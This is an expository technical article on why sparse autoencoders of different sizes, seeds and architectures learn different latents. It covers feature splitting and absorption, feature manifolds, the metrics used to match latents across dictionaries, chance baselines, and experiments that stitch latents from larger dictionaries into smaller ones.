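# Why sparse autoencoders of different sizes, seeds and architectures divide the same features differently

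## What is a dictionary latent, and what would make it a canonical unit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the numbers a larger network computes while processing text or images and rewrites them as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a long list learned in training. People can interpret many of these parts. For example, one responds to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. SAEs have become a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation.

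A second SAE trained on the same network with a longer list, a different random starting point or a different training rule has many parts with no one-to-one counterpart in the first. The network may have a definite list of parts that SAEs recover imperfectly, or there may be no such list.

### Why neurons were not enough

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. The obvious way to interpret an activation is to look at each number separately, because in some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, and each neuron may have its own meaning.

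That occasionally works, but most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. You therefore learn very little from knowing that one is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

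The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if it gives each property its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others, and if only a few properties are present at once. Each neuron's axis then overlaps with many of these directions, so the neuron responds to many properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes this as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

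Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network without polysemantic neurons by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Take one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the remaining three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, but it predicts better on average, with a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. So they left the network as it was and looked for better units afterwards.

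### The sparse autoencoder

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an SAE with two equations, the first for its encoder and the second for its decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** is an activation and **f** is a list of numbers, usually much longer than **x**, with one entry for each latent. The function σ sets negative entries to zero, and in some designs many positive ones too. A latent fires when its entry is above zero. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The full set of latents is the dictionary.

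Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents, with weight λ. The third, used only in some designs, revives latents that have stopped firing.

A dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of directions can rebuild the same activation. The sparsity preference selects one that uses few latents. Designs differ mainly in how they impose that preference.

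The L1 SAE, also called the ReLU or standard SAE, penalises the sum of the latents' activations. This reduces the number of active latents but also shrinks the activations of those that remain, which makes the reconstruction worse. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole training batch, keeping an average of k per example, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their activations.

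Standard L1 training also fixes the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that shuffling the latents, with their encoder and decoder halves kept together, changes the matrices but not the function they compute. Two dictionaries therefore count as the same if they differ only in the order of their latents.

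### Latents and features

An SAE's loss rewards reconstructing activations sparsely, but it doesn't measure whether the latents correspond to anything the network itself uses. Latents are therefore distinguished from features. A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not any SAE has a latent for it. Leask and colleagues make much the same distinction, and Paulo and Belrose reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring a feature to be a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. They leave open whether that structure is a linear direction.

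Earlier papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both an SAE's latents and what those latents are meant to represent in the network. This makes the problem hard to state, because if latents were features, two SAEs that learned different latents from the same network would seem to show that the network had two different sets of features.

### The hope for a true list

The looser usage rested on a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. A small dictionary would then describe the same features more coarsely, and its exact size would not matter much. But they stayed agnostic about whether networks are composed of features, and they allowed that some features might be continuous, with no unique description by a finite number of directions.

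The conjecture was appealing because of its implications for safety. Paulo and Belrose connect it to the hope that a full enumeration of a model's features would let someone verify a claim such as "a model will never lie". Such a check needs a complete list of features, and the list must describe the model rather than artifacts of the tool that produced it.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (it contains every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Each property can be tested with a different kind of experiment.

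Researchers test completeness by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. If inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller one was missing something. To test atomicity, they use a meta-autoencoder, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. A latent that decomposes into a few simpler directions was not atomic. They test uniqueness by comparing SAEs trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same network and the same data in the same order, changed only the seed that sets the random starting weights, and then paired latents across the SAEs by the similarity of their directions.

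These tests are better at showing that a dictionary's latents are not canonical than at showing that they are. A dictionary may contain everything a larger one does, and both may still miss the same features. Runs with different seeds may give similar latents because the network has one natural decomposition, or because both runs used the same sparsity rule. A failed test is evidence that SAEs don't find canonical units, but not that there are none to find. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

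All of this concerns retraining the SAE on a fixed network. Retraining the network itself raises the question of whether separately trained networks arrive at similar representations, which Barez and colleagues discuss as universality. In an early comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different seeds, trained a dictionary on each, and matched each latent to the latent in the other dictionary whose activity correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

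That is decent evidence that the latents are more than an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence on whether a dictionary is unique because, as Bricken and colleagues noted, a poor match could mean either that the two networks represent different things or that the two dictionaries divide the same things differently. Training both dictionaries on the same frozen network rules out the first explanation.

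### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting was the earliest sign that a dictionary depends on its size. The standard example is base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decoded into ordinary ASCII text. Together they seemed to respond to the same text as the original latent.

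The larger dictionary's split between letters and digits reflected a distinction that the network uses. The model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token cannot directly follow another in base64, and the digit latent accordingly gave digits much less support as the next token. The general pattern was not a simple tree, however, because latents at one size could both split and merge at the next.

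Splitting need not cause trouble for someone reading the dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They note that either the pair or a single latent might be more useful, depending on the purpose. Their concern was a second phenomenon, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead.

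Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 in one dictionary seems to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead.

To test whether latent 1085 carried the first-letter information, Chanin and colleagues gave the model a spelling task and removed one latent's contribution at a time. On "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. They had separately used a simple classifier to find a "starts with S" direction. Once they removed only the component of latent 1085 along that direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned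 with that direction as latent 6510 is, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", which compensates for the weaker alignment.

The reward for sparsity causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" activates both. Two separate latents reconstruct this activation with a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41, and uses one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only in the presence of another, absorption appeared. The fault in this setting lies with the SAE, because the researchers had defined the true features themselves and training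 moved away from that correct list. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

### Features that are curves

A token either starts with S or doesn't, but years can be nearer or further apart. 1943 is close to 1944 and far from 1910, and it is useful for a network that represents years to represent that closeness too. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents the years 1900 to 1999. They used an SAE to isolate the year-related part of the activations and found that the years lie along a single curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

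Such a curve is a feature manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a feature varies continuously. A feature manifold can also be a loop, as for the months, or a surface. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same shapes in simple word embeddings as well as in large models, and traced them to statistics of the text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and the loop follows mathematically from that regularity. The word "manifold" implies more than anyone has shown. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, who use it throughout *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), admit that it is partly convention "and partly hope".

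An SAE has to rebuild a curved manifold from straight directions. It can do this by tiling the manifold with several latents that each fire on one part of it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows this with L1 SAEs trained on points of a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered one arc. More latents help because they lower the L1 penalty. If the directions are evenly spaced, a point halfway between two neighbours has a penalty of about 1.41 with four latents and about 1.01 with 24. The gain from adding latents shrinks quickly, but it does not depend on the circle having 24 real parts.

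A boundary, or cut point, is the place on the manifold where one latent stops firing and the next takes over. If a dictionary covers the twentieth century with five latents of twenty years each, its boundaries fall near 1920, 1940, 1960 and 1980. Neighbouring latents usually overlap, so in practice the boundary is where a different latent becomes the strongest. A latent can also fire on several separate stretches of the manifold. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that followed the decade and others that followed the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years.

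In base64 text, letters and digits differ in a way that affects the model's next prediction, which gives a reason to cut between them. On a smooth curve of years, there may be no such reason to cut at 1920 rather than 1925. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different starting weights may therefore lead to different but equally valid tilings.

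## How are latents from two dictionaries matched?

Training leaves latents in an arbitrary order, so latent 412 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 412 in another. Finding a latent's counterpart requires searching the whole other dictionary, using a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing. Researchers use several of each, so a percentage of shared latents means little unless you know which measure and rule produced it.

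### Nearest neighbours

Most measures compare decoder directions. If **d**ᵢ is a direction in dictionary A and **d**′ⱼ a direction in dictionary B, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest rule gives each latent in A its nearest neighbour in B. Averaging over the N latents of A then gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

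$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j)$$

This score dates from the earliest public work on SAEs, and Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace it to a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. It takes little compute, but it can match many latents in A to the same latent in B. It also depends on which dictionary you start from, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the scores from both directions.

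### One-to-one matching

The alternative is to give every latent in A its own partner in B. Among all possible pairings π, one looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing without trying every possible one, but its running time grows with the cube of N. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*). Brzozowski and Chung therefore use nearest neighbours to track dictionaries during training and run the Hungarian algorithm only at the end.

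One-to-one matching assigns every latent a partner, even when no good match exists. Counting shared latents therefore also requires a threshold, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only half of the other's squared length.

Paulo and Belrose compute a second matching from the encoder weights, in addition to the one from the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Each decoder starts as a copy of its encoder, but the two can diverge during training. The average cosine was 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed, so requiring agreement mostly removes pairs that were already poor matches.

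Song and colleagues propose a single average with no threshold, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Despite its name, the score averages absolute cosines between decoder directions, not correlations between activations. Taking the absolute value makes opposite directions count as a perfect match. This makes sense in classical dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative. But in the usual SAE designs activations are never negative, so a latent that adds a direction and a latent that adds its opposite do different things.

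### A worked example

Take two dictionaries with three latents each, in a space of only two dimensions, so that an angle describes each direction. Dictionary A has directions at 10°, 35° and 120°, and dictionary B at 20°, 110° and 90°. The cosines are:

| | b₁ (20°) | b₂ (110°) | b₃ (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (10°) | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| a₂ (35°) | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| a₃ (120°) | −0.17 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

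Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂. All three similarities exceed the 0.7 threshold, and their mean is 0.98. Matching each latent in B to its nearest neighbour in A instead gives a mean of 0.95.

One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. The matching with the highest total similarity pairs a₁ with b₁, a₃ with b₂, and a₂ with b₃. The last pair has a similarity of 0.57. The mean similarity drops to 0.85, which is also the PW-MCC here, and only two of the three latents count as shared.

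Suppose that A's encoder directions equal its decoder directions, while B's encoder directions lie at 20°, 60° and 115°. The encoder matching pairs a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, which contradicts the decoder matching. Only the pair a₁ and b₁ satisfies the strict rule. The same two dictionaries therefore share all, two thirds or one third of their latents, depending on how matches are counted.

The absolute value can also affect the score. If b₃'s decoder direction were at 215°, exactly opposite a₂, PW-MCC would rise from 0.85 to 0.99, even though b₃ would subtract whatever a₂ adds.

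### Counting over many seeds

With two dictionaries, a latent either has a counterpart or it doesn't. With many, you can estimate how likely it is to come back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, pick one dictionary as the anchor, train K others with different seeds, and compute for each anchor latent

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}^{(0)}_i, \mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\right) \ge \theta\right\}$$

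The term in braces is 1 when dictionary k contains a direction whose similarity to the latent is at least θ, again 0.7. The result is the latent's reappearance probability. A latent is stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The main experiment used 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and so 95 comparisons, which means a stable latent had to reappear at least 91 times and an unstable one at most four times.

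Scoring each latent separately, rather than averaging over the dictionary, lets one compare a latent's score with how often it fires or what it responds to. The score depends on θ. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised θ, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every SAE design they tried, but the ranking of the designs did not change.

### How much the pairing rule matters

In real dictionaries, nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching give almost the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found that replacing the Hungarian algorithm with maximum cosine similarity left the fraction of shared latents essentially unchanged. The Hungarian algorithm had already matched most latents to their nearest neighbour, except where that neighbour had another partner, as b₁ did above. Gerasimov and colleagues made the same replacement and compared the two sets of matched latents. The number of latents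 in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.978.

So the example above exaggerates the problem. Its latents are crowded into two dimensions, where several can be close to the same latent. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a latent with a close counterpart rarely has another match that is about as close.

A dictionary can reproduce well across seeds partly because it contains many duplicate latents. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their method on the image model CLIP that left 5,564 near-duplicate latents in a dictionary of about 12,000. Its matched cosine across seeds averaged 0.85, against 0.78 for a version with a single duplicate. The first version's score fell once they removed the duplicates.

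There is also no pairing rule that resolves the mismatch when two dictionaries divide a feature manifold at different points. Suppose one dictionary covers the years in blocks that start in 1900, 1920 and 1940, and another in blocks that start in 1910, 1930 and 1950. The latent for the 1920 block then shares half its years with the 1910 block and half with the 1930 block. One-to-one matching has to pick one of them, and a threshold may reject both. An unmatched latent may therefore represent something the other dictionary lacks or something it divides differently, and you cannot distinguish these cases by cosine similarity alone.

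### What chance would produce

A mean cosine of 0.3 between matched latents could be due to chance rather than weak agreement. Matching pairs each latent with the most similar of thousands of candidates, and even if the candidates were random directions, the most similar one would have a cosine above zero.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The chance that it exceeds t is, to a first approximation, exp(−dt²/2). Among N random candidates, the expected number above t is therefore about N exp(−dt²/2). The best candidate sits near the value of t at which this number is one:

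$$N e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The natural logarithm of 16,384 is about 9.70, so t ≈ √(19.4/768) ≈ 0.16. This approximation is slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, raises the chance level a little because each candidate can then match with either a positive or a negative similarity.

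The chance baseline is higher in spaces with fewer dimensions. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives it from the exact distribution of the largest of many cosines, and the results are within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. On a small network with 128-dimensional activations, TopK dictionaries levelled off at a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. This puts the baseline at about 0.30, twice the figure for Pythia-160M. In the two-dimensional example above, the 0.7 threshold is useless because a random direction has a 58% chance of reaching it with at least one of three other random directions.

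In 768 dimensions, by contrast, two random directions essentially never reach a cosine of 0.7. Chance therefore distorts averages much more than counts of shared latents. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries. When they sorted one pair of dictionaries by matched cosine, 13,640 of about 16,400 pairs scored above 0.58, but 345 scored below 0.195, which is close to chance or under it. They also had a language model write an explanation for each latent and rate the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs in the top group averaged 8.28 and pairs in the bottom group 1.71. The latents that fire most rarely are over-represented among the poor matches, which an overall average doesn't show.

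Some papers now routinely report a baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, for example, runs its matching on two random dictionaries of the same size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows why a baseline is needed. Its dictionaries trained on a limited budget had decoder similarities within 1.5% of chance, even though their reconstruction error seemed to have settled.

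Random directions are still a lenient comparison, because real activations do not spread evenly around zero. If they share a large average component, directions that lie near the data are all similar to one another. Brzozowski and Chung clustered Pythia-160M activations and found a mean cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. A dictionary whose directions stay close to the raw data can score well because of this shared component alone.

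As a harder test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which has learned nothing. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, while SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable set. This is good evidence that high reappearance reflects something about the trained network. Automatic explanations were a poorer guide, since latents from the random network could still get high scores.

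### Shared starting weights

Comparing seeds is informative only if the runs start with different weights. Two SAEs with the same starting weights agree perfectly before training, and some of that agreement can last until training ends.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the positive results of an earlier study, which used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, probably depend on that shared seed. Any measurement of agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries has the same problem.

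Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect of sharing a start by training pairs of TopK SAEs and recording the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) after Hungarian matching. On Pythia-160M, the distance was 0.200 with separate random starts and 0.112 when both SAEs started from the same cluster centres. On the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.433 to 0.068. These figures are an upper estimate of the effect of sharing a start, because part of the gain may come from starting close to the data. Even so, changing the starting weights can have a larger effect than many differences that papers attribute to architecture, which is central to the dispute over archetypal SAEs.

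Their remedy is to plot the distance throughout training. Two separately initialized TopK dictionaries began far apart and steadily converged to a mean distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens, which means the data caused the convergence. A distance that stayed at zero from the first step would not show this. A plot also shows when agreement is temporary. Liu found that reviving dead latents raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without the revival step.

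### Pointing alike and firing alike

Most of the scores above ignore the encoder, so two latents can match well and still fire on different inputs.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and found that 98% of the decoder directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. Yet an SAE from one copy, applied to another copy's activations, had negative explained variance at most layers, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotating the second copy's activations into the first copy's coordinates raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. According to McCann's shorter account, *Features of SAEs are universal*, the SAEs did better on random noise with the right mean and covariance than on the other copy's unrotated activations.

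A random rotation should misalign the decoder directions as well, so their agreement needs a separate explanation. One candidate is that the SAEs shared starting weights. Two SAEs trained on one frozen network receive the same activations, so no rotation separates them, but a high cosine similarity between their decoder directions still doesn't show that their encoders match.

Encoders can also disagree when both SAEs are trained on the same network. Because of absorption, for example, two dictionaries may each have a latent for "starts with S" that points the same way, but only one of the latents fires on "short". To detect this, you can run both SAEs on the same inputs and compare activations. You can correlate how strongly the two latents fire, or ignore strength and divide the number of inputs on which both fire by the number on which at least one does.

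Choi and colleagues report both decoder cosine and activation correlation, and the two can diverge. An SAE that selects its latents one at a time came close to the best method on decoder cosine but scored much lower on correlation. They abbreviate the correlation score as MCC, which Song and colleagues use for cosines. Pairing latents by their activations instead of their decoder directions did not change Choi and colleagues' ranking of methods, so the choice of pairing mattered less than the choice of score. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, similarly objects that cosine scores against known features conflate the decoder's geometry with the encoder's behaviour.

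How alike must two latents be before one can stand in for the other? Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives an exact expression. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the reconstruction, relative to the squared size of what the first one adds, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second list divided by that of the first. The error is zero only if all three equal one.

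Li accepts a match if the error is at most 0.25. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², so an acceptable match needs cρ of at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared latent, have an error of at least 0.51 even if they fire in exactly the same pattern, so they are not interchangeable by Li's standard.

Li also tested whether matched latents have similar effects on the outputs of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removes a latent's contribution, runs the remaining layers, and compares the change in output with the change from removing the latent's match in another seed's SAE. With the same limit of 0.25, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. As a check, Li shuffled the encoders among an SAE's latents but not the decoder directions. Every pair then had a decoder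 cosine of exactly 1, but all 640 pairs failed the test.

In the three main settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, so the strict rule excluded no usable matches. But many pairs that met the rule failed: 208 of 512 in the middle layer of DINOv2, 281 of 1,338 in SigLIP and 226 of 2,016 in a smaller dictionary for a late layer of DINOv2. Li did not test language models, but if they behave similarly, the number of shared latents counted under the strict rule is an upper bound on how many do the same job in both dictionaries.

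## What does a larger dictionary hold that a smaller one lacks?

Leask and colleagues use a method they call SAE stitching to test whether an unmatched latent in a larger dictionary adds information or only divides the same information differently. They move latents from the larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error.

One study used eight SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small, at layer 8 of the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to). The smallest has 768 latents, and each one after it has twice as many as the last, up to 98,304. All eight were trained on the same 300 million tokens of web text with the same penalty weight. The mean squared error falls steadily with size, from 2.72 to 1.14, but the average number of latents active on a token only rises from about 35 to 44. So the largest dictionary describes a token much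 better while using only about nine more latents. It either has latents for things the smallest one ignores or more specific latents for the same things.

### Adding one latent at a time

A stitched SAE takes a set of latents S₀ from one SAE and a set S₁ from another, and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{b}_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{b}_1 + \sum_{i \in S_0} f_{0,i}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in S_1} f_{1,j}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{1,j}$$

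Here f is a latent's activation, **d** is its decoder direction, and **b**₀ and **b**₁ are the constant offsets of the two decoders. The weight α is the share of the latents that come from the first SAE. Mixing the offsets makes almost no difference, because their cosine similarity is at least 0.997. Each latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as before. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so their decoder directions need no rotation.

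The basic test adds a single latent from the larger SAE to the complete smaller one. This doesn't automatically lower the error, because nothing else adjusts to make room for the newcomer. If **r** is what the smaller SAE failed to reconstruct, then a new latent with activation f and unit direction **d** changes the squared error by

$$\|\mathbf{r} - f\mathbf{d}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

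This is negative only if **r** · **d** is more than f/2, meaning that more than half of what the latent would add is missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Otherwise the stitched SAE includes the same information twice and overshoots.

Leask and colleagues call a latent in the larger SAE novel if it adds information that the smaller SAE missed, and a reconstruction latent if it re-describes what the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they approximate this by classifying a latent as novel if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2.

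By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE are novel relative to the smallest. An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of adding each latent on its own:

| Highest cosine with the 768-latent SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

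The shortcut is good at picking out latents that help, but a third of the latents it labels redundant help too. Judged by the error alone, 909 latents would count as adding something, or 59% instead of 43%.

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE respond to words like "suggest" and "note" (cosine similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to "protect" and "security" (0.30). By contrast, both SAEs have a latent for the word "with", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.99. When the "make sure" latent is active rather than inactive, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.703 to 3.292 and the larger one's from 2.225 to 2.518, so the smaller SAE's increase is about twice as large. The same pattern holds on average across all 657 novel latents.

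Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once cuts its reconstruction error by almost 10%, which is good evidence that its dictionary is incomplete. The difference in error between the two SAEs is 18%, so missing information accounts for roughly half of the larger SAE's advantage in reconstruction.

Size also seems to matter more here than retraining. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7.

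### Why the threshold falls near 0.7

Leask and colleagues chose the threshold by exploratory analysis, at roughly the point where most added latents went from lowering the error to raising it. Bussmann and Leask call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but the formula above gives a reason to expect a value near 0.7.

Suppose an activation contains a component f**d**, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it with a single latent whose direction has cosine c with **d**. At best, that latent leaves a share 1 − c² of the component along **d** unexplained. Adding the new latent helps if that share is more than half, that is, if c is below 1/√2 (about 0.71).

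Shrinkage may partly explain why so many latents above the threshold still lowered the error. L1 training shrinks activations, so the smaller SAE's reconstruction is too small even for features it has latents for. By the same calculation, if both SAEs shrink activations by 12%, adding a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to an existing one neither raises nor lowers the error. Some of the 281 latents may therefore be compensating for shrinkage. Others may point in a similar direction to an existing latent but fire on inputs where that latent doesn't.

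The crossover was at about 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, that reconstruct the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Leask and colleagues don't explain the lower value, but you would expect it if several latents in the smaller SAE usually reconstruct one component together. When the latents' directions are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines with the component add up, so four latents with a cosine of 0.4 cover 64% of it. Because the thresholds differ, a latent whose best cosine is 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the proportions can't be compared between the models.

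### Swapping groups of latents

To find which latents in the smaller SAE the reconstruction latents should replace, Leask and colleagues draw a bipartite graph with the smaller SAE's latents on one side and the larger SAE's on the other. They connect two latents if their cosine similarity is above the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit, replacing its latents from the smaller SAE with its latents from the larger one.

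They used this to move from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. At each stage, they first added the novel latents one at a time, which raised the average number of active latents. Then they swapped the connected groups, which lowered that number. Both steps reduced the error on average.

Most individual swaps, however, raise the error while reducing the number of active latents. This suggests that the main benefit of reconstruction latents is a sparser description, although the average error can still improve if a few swaps help a lot. The same procedure led smoothly from one Gemma Scope SAE to the other, and Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs on Pythia-410M.

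Bussmann and Leask also tried leaving out the swaps, collecting only the novel latents from SAEs of successive sizes into one "Frankenstein" SAE and retraining its decoder. With 40,214 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But it is hard to say how impressive this is, because Frankenstein SAEs use far more latents per token, which can lower any SAE's error. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

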